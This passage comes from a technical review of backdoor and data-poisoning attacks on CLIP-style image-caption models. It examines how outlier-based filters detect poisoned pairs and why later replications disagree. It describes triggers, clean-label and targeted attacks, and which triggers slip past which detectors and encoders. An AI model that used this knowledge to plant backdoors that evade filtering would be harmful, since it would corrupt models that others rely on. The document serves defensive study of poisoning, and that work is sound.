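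The same researchers found that triggered images form an exceptionally dense cluster. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between two triggered images was smaller than the average distance within any of the ten clean classes. They therefore proposed the opposite of Huang and colleagues' filter, one that deletes the densest clusters. With 1% of the data poisoned, a version using the DBSCAN clustering method caught 96.6% of the triggered images and wrongly removed 10.2% of the clean ones. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but caught 80.1% of the triggered ones, and the retrained model still had an ASR of 43.8%. OPTICS, a slower clustering method, caught 99.6% of the triggered images without removing any clean ones.

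Triggered images can be both densely clustered and mixed with clean ones if they form a tight cluster inside the region of the target class. The clean target images around the cluster would have many triggered neighbours, while a triggered image might have hardly any clean ones. The entanglement ratio measures only the triggered neighbours of clean images, whereas SLOF depends on the clean neighbours of triggered images.

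The two studies also differ in almost everything that affects the result:

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What training matches | images with captions | two altered copies of an image |
| Training data | about 2.3 million web images | about 50,000 images in 10 or 100 classes |
| Poisoning rate | from 0.01% | 1%, and 5% in one test |
| Images that get the trigger | mostly unrelated to the target | pictures of the target in the contrastive attacks |
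| Where the filter looks for neighbours | a random batch of 2,048 | the whole training set |
| What gives poisons away | sparse surroundings | dense surroundings |

Much of the disagreement about density comes from the choice of reference points. One per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 triggered images, and a clustering method run on the whole set will find a dense group. In a random batch from CC3M at 0.01%, the same method would usually find one triggered image or none. Conversely, a search of all of CC3M for unusually small k-dists might find the poisons that Huang and colleagues find by their large k-dists, but it would also find every clean image that has been copied many times on the web.

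The mixing with clean images matters more to the attack. In image-only training, the trigger links the triggered images to one another, but only their visible content links them to the target, and the attack needs both links. When Li and colleagues enlarged the patch, the attack's success against BYOL rose from 10.7% at a patch size of 1 to 65.6% at 10, then fell to 2.0% at 15, presumably because the largest patches drowned out the content. For the frequency-based trigger, they also measured the entanglement ratio, which rose and fell with the attack's success. A supervised attack does not need this balance, because the label links the triggered images to the target, and its success stayed near 100% as the trigger grew.

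CLIP is closer to the supervised case when the attacker replaces the captions. The caption links a patched deer to bananas, so nothing in the picture has to look like a banana, and the triggered images can end up far from clean banana pictures. But training pulls both groups towards captions about bananas, which could bring them closer together. If it does, clean banana pictures would be good candidates for the unexplained outsiders at 1% and 5%.

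A clean-label attack on CLIP is closest to what Li and colleagues studied, because it also adds the trigger to pictures of the target. Mixing should be most likely there, though the trigger may matter too. In one test, Li and colleagues ran SCAn, a detector that looks for two populations within a class, at a setting that wrongly flagged 2% of clean images. Under SimCLR, it caught 28.0% of images with the frequency-based trigger and 76.7% of those with a patch. Under supervised training, it caught 68.0% and 85.5%. A patch therefore seems to make triggered images easier to separate, even when the attack depends on mixing.

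The two studies do not contradict each other, but Li and colleagues' results mean that distance from clean data needs to be checked for each kind of attack. One could calculate the entanglement ratio on a poisoned CLIP model, then the reverse ratio, which is the fraction of a triggered image's neighbours that are clean pictures of the target. Doing this for both replaced-caption and clean-label attacks, at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 1%, would show whether the isolation comes from where CLIP embeds the triggered images or mostly from how few of them a batch contains.

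## What the detector catches in datasets of millions of pairs

Huang and colleagues tested the detector by poisoning copies of CC3M in ten ways. They trained a detector model on each copy, scored all 2.3 million pairs and checked how high the poisoned ones ranked. They did this once with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder and once with a ViT-B/16. They had enough compute for only one training run per setting, so small differences between the results may be due to chance.

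### Ten attacks on two encoders

Six of the attacks use a single trigger and replace the captions with ones about bananas. The triggers are:

- the checkerboard patch
- a photo filter called Nashville, which shifts the colours of the whole image
- a slight warping of the image (WaNet)
- a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the image (Blend)
- a faint, regular wave pattern (SIG)
- a pattern that an optimisation procedure designs for attacking contrastive learning (BLTO)

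The clean-label attack also uses the patch. Two more attacks combine the patch, the filter and the warping. One uses the same target for all three triggers, and the other uses a different target for each. The tenth attack is targeted poisoning, also with banana captions.

For the ResNet-50, the patch and the targeted attack used 230 poisoned pairs (0.01%), the clean-label attack used about 1,600 (0.07%), and the others used 2,300 (0.1%). The rates for ViT-B/16 were the same, except that the patch needed 0.1%. The table gives attack success and detection results as percentages. Huang and colleagues published no FPR@95 for the optimised trigger.

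| Attack | ResNet-50: ASR | ResNet-50: SLOF AUC / FPR@95 | ViT-B/16: ASR | ViT-B/16: SLOF AUC / FPR@95 | ViT-B/16: k-dist AUC / FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 99.86 / 0.25 | 99.8 | 96.42 / 22.91 | 98.48 / 6.23 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 99.61 / 0.27 | 41.4 | 97.71 / 12.77 | 99.06 / 1.23 |
| Warping | 83.8 | 99.85 / 0.30 | 12.2 | 96.59 / 22.06 | 98.45 / 4.83 |
| Overlaid picture | 75.9 | 99.88 / 0.03 | 95.8 | 88.43 / 62.72 | 99.68 / 0.07 |
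| Wave pattern | 67.3 | 99.69 / 0.04 | 82.9 | 97.33 / 13.00 | 99.33 / 0.15 |
| Optimised trigger | 98.3 | 99.86 / – | 13.2 | 94.36 / – | 91.24 / – |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0 | 97.10 / 11.23 | 19.0 | 71.48 / 79.08 | 69.22 / 84.17 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 99.66 / 0.21 | 28.5 | 96.59 / 21.60 | 95.50 / 28.40 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7 | 98.74 / 4.36 | 36.2 | 86.16 / 56.07 | 78.28 / 68.86 |
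| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 | 99.96 / 0.06 | 100.0 | 98.51 / 5.72 | 95.71 / 6.10 |

With the ResNet-50, SLOF reached an AUC above 99.6% on eight of the ten attacks. A defender would have to delete about 5,750 clean pairs to catch 95% of the 230 patched ones, but that is only 0.25% of the 2.3 million. The clean-label attack was harder to detect, possibly because a patched picture of a banana stays closer to clean pictures of bananas than a patched picture of a deer does. Using three targets instead of one at the same overall poisoning rate also made detection harder, though the reason is less clear.

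Isolation forest, the global method, did nearly as well with this encoder. Its AUC was at least 98.3% on every attack except the clean-label one, where it was 94.0%. Most triggered images must therefore lie far from the bulk of the data, and comparing them with their neighbours improves detection only slightly.

Detection was much worse with ViT-B/16, and the patch attack shows that a filter with a high AUC can still delete many clean pairs. SLOF's AUC of 96.42% means that, on average, 3.58% of the clean pairs outscore a poisoned one. With that average, most poisons could still rank near the top of the list and a few much lower. For example, the AUC would be about the same if 2.5% of the clean pairs outscored each of the top 95% of poisons and 24% outscored each of the rest. SLOF's FPR@95 was 22.91%, so catching 95% of the poisoned pairs (2,185 of 2,300) means deleting more than half a million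 clean ones.

Some attacks may have been hard to detect partly because they barely worked on ViT-B/16, and the filter relies on an encoder that has learned the trigger. This could explain why SLOF's AUC was only 71.48% on the clean-label attack, which had an ASR of 19.0%. It doesn't explain why SLOF's FPR@95 was 62.72% on the overlaid picture, which succeeded 95.8% of the time. Only 12.2% of warped test images were classified as the target, but k-dist still separated warped images well, so an encoder can set triggered images apart without placing them near the target's captions.

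k-dist beat SLOF on five of the six single triggers with replaced captions. The gap was largest for the overlaid picture, where k-dist needed to flag only 0.07% of the clean pairs. This could happen if the triggered images were in a sparse region where the clean images around them were almost as isolated. SLOF would divide one large distance by another and get a score near 1, while k-dist would keep the large distance. DAO had an even higher FPR@95 than SLOF in this case, at 71.68%.

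SLOF did better than k-dist on the other five attacks, though, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell from the table which score to use. They could delete every pair that ranks high on either score, but they would lose more clean data.

### Why methods built for backdoors did worse

Huang and colleagues also ran three earlier methods for finding poisoned data. Members of their team had helped develop two of them. All three methods rely on signs of poisoning other than isolation.

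Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that image classifiers learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, and for six of these the average loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Their method therefore treats an unusually low loss early in training as a sign that an example is backdoored.

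On CLIP with a ResNet-50, this gave AUCs between 28% and 64%. The noise from random batches could explain results near 50%, but not the 28% for the patch, where poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* suggests a possible reason. Clean pairs about the same subject push the model in the same direction, so their images and captions quickly become similar. The few poisoned pairs don't reinforce each other in this way, so their images and captions become similar more slowly early in training. The patch attack on CC3M also had a poisoning rate a thousand times lower than the CIFAR-10 attacks, and Li, Koren and colleagues saw the loss on backdoored images fall more slowly at lower poisoning rates.

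Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, introduce Cognitive Distillation, a method that looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. It optimises a mask for each image, keeping the pixels that matter and replacing the rest with noise. In a backdoored classifier, an image with the trigger needs only a small mask, because a few pixels of the trigger decide the output. For CLIP, the rule had to be reversed, so large masks counted as suspicious.

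With the reversed rule and a ResNet-50, Cognitive Distillation had an AUC above 95% on nine of the ten attacks, and it slightly beat SLOF on targeted poisoning. It did no better than guessing on the clean-label attack. Huang, Erfani and colleagues suspect that the replaced captions give the model one strong signal, like a class label, whereas the unaltered captions in a clean-label attack vary too much. The reversed rule also failed for the patch on ViT-B/16, with an AUC of 8.40%. The original rule would have given 91.60% there, but a defender cannot know which rule is right.

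Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, look for captions that do not fit their images. Their defence, SafeCLIP, first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone for five epochs (passes through the data). If a picture of a cat has a caption about planes, the picture should end up near other cat pictures and the caption near other captions about planes. SafeCLIP then trains the encoders to match images with captions for one epoch, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. Finally, it fits two bell curves to the image-caption similarities and counts a pair as safe only if the probability that it belongs to the curve with the higher average similarity is above 0.9.

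Yang and colleagues found that after one epoch of ordinary CLIP training, the image-caption similarities of poisoned pairs were indistinguishable from those of clean pairs. SafeCLIP therefore has to sort the data before the model has learned the backdoor, while the outlier filter works only after it has.

In Huang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, SafeCLIP's detection step had AUCs between 46% and 86%. It did about as well as guessing on the clean-label attack, in which the captions match the images. Yang and colleagues' own results also suggest that it has trouble with such pairs. In a test on a million pairs, they added triggers to correctly captioned images and reported that 94.5% of these ended up outside the safe set. But the safe set held only about 11% of the data at that stage, so nearly 89% of all pairs were outside it too.

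The outlier scores were also much faster to calculate. Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation on the same hardware. These times exclude the about 100 GPU-hours needed to train the detector model.

### Two larger datasets

Huang and colleagues repeated the detection tests on CC12M and on RedCaps, a set of about 12 million image-caption pairs from Reddit, using only the ResNet-50. SLOF's AUC was at least 99.3% for eight of the nine attacks on CC12M and at least 97.0% for seven of the nine on RedCaps.

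The clean-label attack was again the hardest to detect. SLOF's AUC fell from 97.10% on CC3M to 89.73% on CC12M and 89.25% on RedCaps, although the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three. On the two larger datasets, an average of more than 10% of clean pairs scored higher than a given clean-label poison.

The plain patch was also harder to find in RedCaps, with an AUC of 93.74%. Isolation forest and k-dist both scored within 0.2 points of this, so the drop does not come from the way SLOF compares neighbours. Either the patched images were less isolated there or Reddit has more clean images that look just as unusual. For both datasets, Huang and colleagues published AUCs but no FPR@95 and did not retrain any models on the filtered data, so the evidence that filtering stops an attack comes only from CC3M.

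### Retraining on what is left

Huang and colleagues tested the filter as a defence by scoring the poisoned copies of CC3M with DAO, deleting the top 10% of pairs and training new ResNet-50 models on the rest. They also ran SafeCLIP and RoCLIP as complete training methods. SafeCLIP keeps training on the images and captions outside its safe set separately, rather than deleting those pairs, and adds more pairs to the safe set after each epoch. RoCLIP keeps a pool of random captions and, every few epochs, matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own.

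Both methods also train on images alone, which tends to improve CLIP models, so Huang and colleagues trained another set of models on the filtered data with similar extra objectives for a fairer comparison. The table shows attack success rates in percent, and the bottom row shows the range of zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtered | Filtered, extra objectives |
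|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Warping | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Overlaid picture | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Wave pattern | 67.3 | 48.2 | 68.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
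| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Clean accuracy* | 16.2–17.1 | 12.2–15.2 | 16.5–17.6 | 15.8–16.7 | 17.4–17.9 |

Filtering alone brought the success rate of seven of the nine attacks below 1%. Deleting a random 10% of the dataset could not have done this, because it would have left about 207 of the 230 patched pairs.

The photo filter attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time, even though its poisons were easy to detect. At most about 90 of its 2,300 poisons can have survived a 10% cut. DAO's AUC was 99.62%, so on average 0.38% of the clean pairs outscored a poison. Any poison that survived the cut must have had nearly 10% of the clean pairs above it, so if more than about 4% of the poisons had survived, the average would have been higher than 0.38%. For the attack with three targets, the FPR@95 implies a limit of about 115 survivors, and the attack still succeeded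 15.0% of the time.

For the clean-label attack, DAO needed to flag 11.45% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of the poisons, so removing 10% of the pairs must have missed at least 80 poisons. The retrained model still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0%, so recall alone doesn't predict the ASR after retraining. The missed poisons may have been the ones whose trigger influenced the model least, or this attack may need more poisoned pairs to work.

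With the extra objectives, no attack on the filtered data succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and accuracy was higher than with no defence. Huang and colleagues did not train with these objectives on unfiltered data, so we can't tell from their results how much the filtering and the objectives each contributed. The objectives alone probably did not stop the attacks, because similar ones mostly failed in *CleanCLIP* when training started on poisoned data.

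SafeCLIP's results in the table conflict with those of its inventors, Yang and colleagues, who report ASRs on CC3M of 0% for a patch, warping, a clean-label attack and targeted poisoning, and 0.3% for an overlaid picture. Huang and colleagues' retest found 53.6% for the overlaid picture. A heavier attack cannot explain the difference, because they used a poisoning rate of 0.1% and Yang and colleagues used 0.15%. Differences in the triggers, the test images or the implementation might explain it. The retest's 100% for targeted poisoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues attacked only one image. Yang and colleagues tried 16 images, and none of the attacks worked. RoCLIP's inventors report that it reduced the ASR of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%, so one successful attack on RoCLIP would not be surprising either.

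### How much to delete

A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has to guess where to put the threshold. Huang and colleagues found that deleting the top 1% was enough to stop the patch attack and 5% was enough to mitigate the others. They suggest adjusting the threshold to balance accuracy and security. But the defender can measure only accuracy, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which they do not have.

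It makes sense here to delete more pairs than seems necessary, as long as losing the clean ones does little harm. On CC3M, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, at least 999 of every 1,000 pairs in the top 10% are clean, but deleting them lowered zero-shot accuracy by only about a quarter of a point on average. Some of these pairs were useless anyway, such as placeholder images with the text "this image is no longer available".

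The filter's effect on accuracy was less uniform when Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' embeddings for seven image datasets. For six of the eight attacks, average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. It dropped from 57.3% to 54.2% for the attack with three triggers and one target, and from 57.8% to 56.7% for the one with three targets. There was only one run for each, so it is hard to tell whether the filter caused these drops.

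SafeCLIP sets its threshold from the shape of the similarity distribution rather than from a guess, but this would be hard to do with outlier scores. When only one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, two bell curves fitted to the scores would most likely describe two kinds of clean pair, because the poisons are too few to affect the fit.

Another filter, TraceGuard, adapts its threshold to how well several rankings agree. Li and colleagues rank all pairs in five ways, mostly by how the neighbours of an image relate to the neighbours of its caption. Each pair gets a point for every ranking that places it in the top 10%. For each possible cut, which removes a share p of the data, TraceGuard calculates the contrast c, the average number of points inside the cut minus the average outside. It then picks the cut with the largest value of

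$$p\,(c-2)$$

If the top 5% of pairs has a contrast of 3.5 and the top 10% has a contrast of 2.6, their values are 0.075 and 0.06, so TraceGuard starts with the top 5%. It may then replace this set with a related one, such as all pairs that share an uncommon phrase with many of the suspect pairs.

The adaptive cut helped when there were more poisons than a fixed cut could remove. When the BadCLIP++ attack poisoned 20% of the data, a fixed 5% cut left an attack success rate of 97.60%, while the adaptive cut reduced it to 4.00%. But TraceGuard missed this attack's poisons at all four poisoning rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested. Even with its adaptive threshold, it also deleted between 5% and 20% of the pairs in datasets that contained no poison. If an attacker can poison only 0.01% or 0.1% of a web dataset, a fixed cut of 5% or 10% already removes far more pairs than the attacker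 poisoned, so catching the poisons depends on how the scores rank them.

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the most suspicious 1% of the data and then trains the model to do badly on it. This removed a backdoor from a classifier even when half of the data was poisoned. In CC3M with 230 poisons, however, the top 1% is 23,000 pairs, so the model would mostly be unlearning clean data.

### Filtering with one encoder and training another

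Removing a fixed 10% of pairs is more than enough with the ResNet-50 but not with ViT-B/16. With ViT-B/16, SLOF would catch 95% of the poisoned pairs in only one of the nine attacks with a published FPR@95. Huang and colleagues therefore propose filtering with a ResNet-50 even if the final model will use a different encoder.

Attacks using the overlaid picture and the wave pattern succeeded more often on ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 still detected them better, with AUCs of 99.88% and 99.69%. Training a separate detector adds little compute if the final model is large, since the defender needs only one additional small model.

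But all of the retrained models used a ResNet-50, so the experiments do not test the case the proposal is meant for. Up to 115 poisons could survive a 10% cut in some of these attacks, and they might have more effect on another encoder, particularly as Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to backdoor. A trigger that works on a vision transformer but does not affect the ResNet-50 would be a bigger problem, because there would be no reason for its poisoned pairs to stand out in the detector model's embeddings. The detector's high scores also depend on details of the set-up that other researchers may not reproduce, and Li and colleagues later measured its recall at only 4.8% on a patch attack.

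## Which model supplies the embeddings

The outlier filter can use embeddings from any CLIP model, but it relies on the model having learned the trigger. The example code that Ecosyste.ms reproduces includes a comment that the model must be a "CLIP encoder trained on these images". That training takes a lot of compute, so a defender may want to use a frozen encoder instead, such as one of OpenAI's released CLIP models. The isolation of backdoored pairs is much harder to see in a frozen encoder's embeddings, which may be why later tests of the filter produced such different results.

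### What each kind of encoder responds to

Suppose a photograph of a deer and all its neighbours have a k-dist of 0.80, so the photograph's SLOF is 1. An attacker then pastes the checkerboard patch into a corner. A frozen encoder has not learned to associate the patch with anything, so the embedding still depends mainly on the deer and might move by only 0.05. Moving a point cannot change its k-dist by more than the distance moved, so the new k-dist is at most 0.85. If the neighbours stay the same, SLOF is at most about 1.06, and many clean images will score higher.

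In a detector model, training has pulled every patched image towards captions about bananas. The patched deer image may now be far from other deer images, with a k-dist of 1.20. If its new neighbours have k-dists of 0.80, its SLOF is 1.5.

A frozen encoder will respond more to a trigger that covers the whole image, but the image won't necessarily be isolated in embedding space. For example, a photograph with a colour filter probably has an embedding close to those of the many other filtered photographs on the web.

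The patch barely changes a frozen encoder's embedding of a deer photo, so the photo has low similarity to a caption about a banana. This mismatch can be used to filter the data. In their tests of TraceGuard, Li and colleagues deleted the pairs with the lowest image-caption similarity, which people usually calculate with a public CLIP model. This removed 97.4% of the patched pairs and 4.55% of the clean ones. A detector model has learned to match the patch with the banana caption, so in its embeddings the image looks isolated but no longer mismatched with its caption. A clean-label attack creates no mismatch, so a frozen encoder's embeddings show neither a mismatch nor an isolated image.

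A frozen encoder could also have already learned the trigger if its own training data contained the same poison, and the defender could not easily tell.

### What the 15 minutes leave out

Huang and colleagues' figure of 15 minutes to clean CC3M on four A100s covers only the scoring, which takes one GPU-hour. Training the detector for 30 passes through the data takes about another 100 GPU-hours. The filtering therefore happens before the final training run but after the detector has been trained.

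If the final model is the same size as the detector, filtering roughly doubles the total training compute. The defender uses 100 GPU-hours to train the detector, one to score the pairs and about 90 to train the final model on the 90% of pairs that remain. The detector also contains the backdoor, so it is unsafe to use for anything else. It has learned only the triggers in its training data, and a new batch of scraped pairs may contain others.

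A shorter training run might be enough. The detector has to respond to the trigger but doesn't otherwise need to be a good model, and Yang and colleagues found that after a single pass, poisoned images matched their captions as well as clean images did. But the scores also depend on clean images having close neighbours, and they may not have them in a barely trained model's embeddings.

Frozen encoders avoid the time needed to train a model on the suspect data first. For datasets of about 100,000 pairs, TraceGuard takes roughly half an hour to an hour to embed the pairs and choose which to delete. Chen and colleagues report that their filter, CASCADE, adds 12 minutes to training on CC3M. It looks for captions that fit their images badly and resemble one another. Both filters skip the initial training, but neither relies on isolation.

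### Neighbour density with a frozen encoder

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a test of how well neighbour density can be used to detect poisoned pairs when the encoder is frozen. They embedded five poisoned datasets with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and measured how densely other images surround each image and how densely other captions surround each caption. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the clean pairs. Flagging pairs at random at that rate would catch 5% of the poisons. The table gives all results in percent.

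| Attack | How it works | ASR | Caught by image density | Caught by caption density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | an optimised visual trigger with natural captions | 69.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | an ordinary trigger word and slight changes to the image | 79.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | a concept already present in natural images as the trigger | 100.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Shadowcast | plausible pairs that pass one concept off as another | 97.2 | 3 | 0 |
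| MP-Nav | a similar attack with specially selected concepts and images | 94.3 | 75 | 0 |

Neither score did much better than chance, except image density on MP-Nav. A third score, unimodal density, caught at most 7% on any attack.

Deleting pairs based on such scores didn't stop attacks either. Li and colleagues averaged each pair's ranks on the three densities and on image-caption similarity, deleted the most suspicious pairs and retrained. The Text-Guided Backdoor still succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 28.4% after deleting the same number of pairs at random. The figures were 62.0% and 57.5% for BadCLIP, and 87.9% and 88.8% for its successor, BadCLIP++.

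The exception may not help a filter that looks for isolated images. Li and colleagues attribute the 75% to how MP-Nav selects its images, which concentrates them in one visual neighbourhood. If that is right, the images were detected because they were close together. Huang and colleagues' detector caught only 10% of the same attack's poisons in Li and colleagues' main comparison, as expected if the images were not isolated. The 75% also probably means only 15 images out of 20, since every recall published for MP-Nav is a multiple of 5%.

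These results are good evidence against using raw density with a frozen encoder, but they don't test SLOF or DAO directly. Li and colleagues measured density, not the ratio between a point's density and its neighbours'. They also searched for neighbours in the whole dataset, where a poison's nearest neighbours can all be other poisons. Huang and colleagues search within random batches instead. None of the five attacks is a plain patch with replaced captions.

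The BadCLIP row needs extra caution. Image-caption similarity caught 2% of BadCLIP's poisons in this experiment, at a false positive rate of 5%, but 97.7% in the main comparison, at a false positive rate of 3.6%. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the two BadCLIP datasets may not be equivalent.

Results also vary between frozen encoders. TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4% of poisons across 19 attacks with the ViT-B/32 it normally uses. When Li and colleagues replaced only this encoder, the average was 72% with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 67% with its ResNet-50, 63% with a ViT-B/32 from the OpenCLIP project and 28% with Google's SigLIP. On the patch attack, recall was 100% with the first three replacements and 12.2% with SigLIP. A defender has no poisoned examples to test encoders on, so they can't tell in advance which one will work.

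### Two tests that disagree

Two later papers compare Huang and colleagues' detector with other methods. Li and colleagues report that it caught 4.8% of the poisons in a patch attack and 7.4% on average over their 19 attacks. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that it had a mean AUC of 0.93 over nine attacks. Both groups say they used official code where it was available, but their tests differ in other ways.

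| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the patch test | 2.3 million from CC3M | 100,000 from CC3M | CC3M, about 3.3 million |
| Poisoning rate | 0.01% with ResNet-50 | about 0.5%, judging by the published rates | 0.5% |
| Encoder used for detection | trained on the suspect data | not stated | ResNet-50, training not described |
| Threshold | top 10% for retraining | not stated, apparently about 5% | not stated for retraining |
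| Result for the patch | AUC of 99.86% | recall of 4.8%, with 4.95% of clean pairs flagged | AUC of 95.27% |

Testers who use the official code may still use different encoders, because the published scripts train a model first, while the short example accepts any model the user supplies and specifies the right kind only in a comment. The instructions end with calculating the AUC and give no threshold for deleting pairs, so anyone who reports recall has to choose one.

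In Li and colleagues' test of the patch, the detector caught about 24 of what appear to be 500 poisons, and deleting the same share of pairs at random would have caught about 25. Huang and colleagues needed to flag only 0.25% of clean pairs to catch 95% of patched ones, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain this result. Nor can the higher poisoning rate, since Huang and colleagues' AUC was 100.00% at poisoning rates of both 0.1% and 1%.

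Using a vision transformer would have made detection worse, but not this much worse. Huang and colleagues' published AUC and FPR@95 for a ViT-B/16 trained on the suspect data imply that, with 5% of clean pairs flagged, SLOF catches at least 46% of patch-backdoored pairs and DAO at least 30%.

The filter's recall was 4.2% on the seven attacks that target image-caption contrastive training, even lower than its 7.4% average across all 19 attacks. The low average therefore doesn't seem to come from using the filter outside its intended setting, although nine of the attacks target models that generate text about images, and one of the datasets has only 512 examples, a quarter of the batch size that Huang and colleagues used.

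The results for targeted poisoning and two other attacks also look odd because the detector flagged no pairs at all, poisoned or clean. A rule that deletes a fixed share of the data would always flag some pairs, so either the threshold was a fixed score or those runs failed. On the other attacks, the detector caught 8.8% of poisons on average and flagged 4.5% of clean pairs.

A frozen encoder is the simplest explanation for the patch result, since the patch would barely change its embeddings. But the detector caught 50% of Shadowcast's poisons, while image density with the frozen ViT-B/32 caught 3%, which is some evidence against this explanation. The detector may have used a different encoder, or the density ratio may have picked up something that raw density missed.

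The small dataset is another possible cause. A CLIP model trained from scratch on 100,000 pairs trains on 23 times fewer images per pass than one trained on 2.3 million, so its clean embeddings may be scattered enough to make many ordinary images look isolated. The model should still be able to learn the trigger, since 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of only 50,000 were enough for Carlini and Terzis.

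However, Li and colleagues' retraining results suggest that the patch attack was unreliable in their set-up. Nearly all the changes in its success rate are multiples of 12.5 points, so they probably measured it on only eight cases. The success rate fell by 62.5 points after filtering with Huang and colleagues' detector, which had caught 4.8% of the poisons, but by only 37.5 points after filtering with TraceGuard, which had caught them all. Each defence had its own undefended model for comparison. The success rate fell by 87.5 points with one defence, so its undefended model must have started at 87.5% or more. It rose by 75 points with another, whose undefended model must therefore have started at 25% or less. If the backdoor took hold in some runs and not in others, a detector model could have missed it by chance.

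The recall figure is less noisy because it comes from hundreds of poisons, but the model behind it isn't described. An ordering mistake could have the same effect as using the wrong encoder, for example if someone appended all 500 poisons to the end of the file and scored it without shuffling.

One could directly compare a frozen ViT-B/32 with a ResNet-50 trained on 100,000 pairs by scoring those pairs with both models and publishing the AUC for each. Before scoring, one would check that the trained model has the backdoor. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, each training run would take four or five A100 GPU-hours, so it would be easy to repeat several times.

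### Problems with the higher figure

Chen and colleagues' mean AUC of 0.93 seems to support the detector, but for two attacks the figures in their table contradict each other. The table gives DAO's AUC and its false positive rate at 100% recall for each attack. On the patch attack, DAO flagged 2.06% of clean pairs by the time it had caught every poison. Every poison therefore scored higher than the 97.94% of clean pairs that DAO didn't flag, so the AUC should be at least 0.979, but the table gives 0.953. For the overlaid picture, the false positive rate is 3.33%, so the AUC should be at least 0.967, but the table gives 0.845. The other seven pairs of figures are consistent.

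Many entries are also identical to results that Huang and colleagues had already published. The two papers share four attacks and three detection methods (Anti-Backdoor Learning, SafeCLIP and DAO), and both report an AUC and a false positive rate for each combination. Of these 24 comparable entries, 17 match to the last digit.

| Method and measure in Chen and colleagues' table | Matching entries | What the same numbers are in Huang and colleagues' tables |
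|---|---|---|
| DAO, AUC | 4 of 4 | AUC with ViT-B/16 |
| DAO, false positive rate at 100% recall | 0 of 4 | – |
| SafeCLIP, AUC | 3 of 4 | AUC with ResNet-50 |
| SafeCLIP, false positive rate at 100% recall | 4 of 4 | false positive rate at 95% recall with ResNet-50 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, AUC | 3 of 4 | AUC with ResNet-50 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, false positive rate at 100% recall | 3 of 4 | false positive rate at 95% recall with ResNet-50 |

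Chen and colleagues report using a ResNet-50 and poisoning 0.5% of the pairs. The matching DAO figures come from a ViT-B/16 and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The seven matching false positive rates also have different meanings in the two papers. They could be correct in both only if catching the last 5% of poisons never required flagging additional clean pairs.

The results after retraining match too. With DAO filtering, Chen and colleagues report attack success rates of 0.00% for the patch, 0.60% for the overlaid picture, 0.50% for warping and 0.20% for the wave pattern. To one decimal place, these are the same rates Huang and colleagues had published. Yet the models were very different. Chen and colleagues' undefended models classified about 59% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 16% to 17% for Huang and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate a thousand times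 lower, and probably started from OpenAI's trained weights instead of training from scratch.

Chen and colleagues may have copied some figures from the earlier paper or mixed up results when compiling the table. They report re-implementing the other defences under the same settings, which doesn't explain the matching figures. Whatever the reason, the table can't count as an independent replication.

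Five of the nine AUCs for DAO, ranging from 0.83 to 0.97, are arithmetically possible and have no counterpart in Huang and colleagues' results, so they may be new measurements. But we don't know whether the detector was frozen, fine-tuned from public weights or trained from scratch on the suspect data, so we can't use them to decide between the explanations for Li and colleagues' low recall.

The detector's strong results still rest on Huang and colleagues' own experiments. They have released their backdoored models and code, so other researchers can recalculate the scores without training each model again, which takes 100 GPU-hours. That would check the scoring, but a real replication would also require training new detector models.

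## The backdoor nobody planted in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison. They ranked the pairs by DAO and found two odd kinds of image: placeholders for pictures that had disappeared from the web, and a large set of similar birthday cake images. They concluded from the cake images that CC3M contains an unintentional backdoor, and that a public CLIP model has learned it.

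Some pairs will score highest in any dataset, so high scores in an unpoisoned dataset cannot show that it contains a backdoor. The claim depends on a second test, in which the researchers searched for a pattern that makes a model classify unrelated images as the cakes.

### Placeholders and cakes

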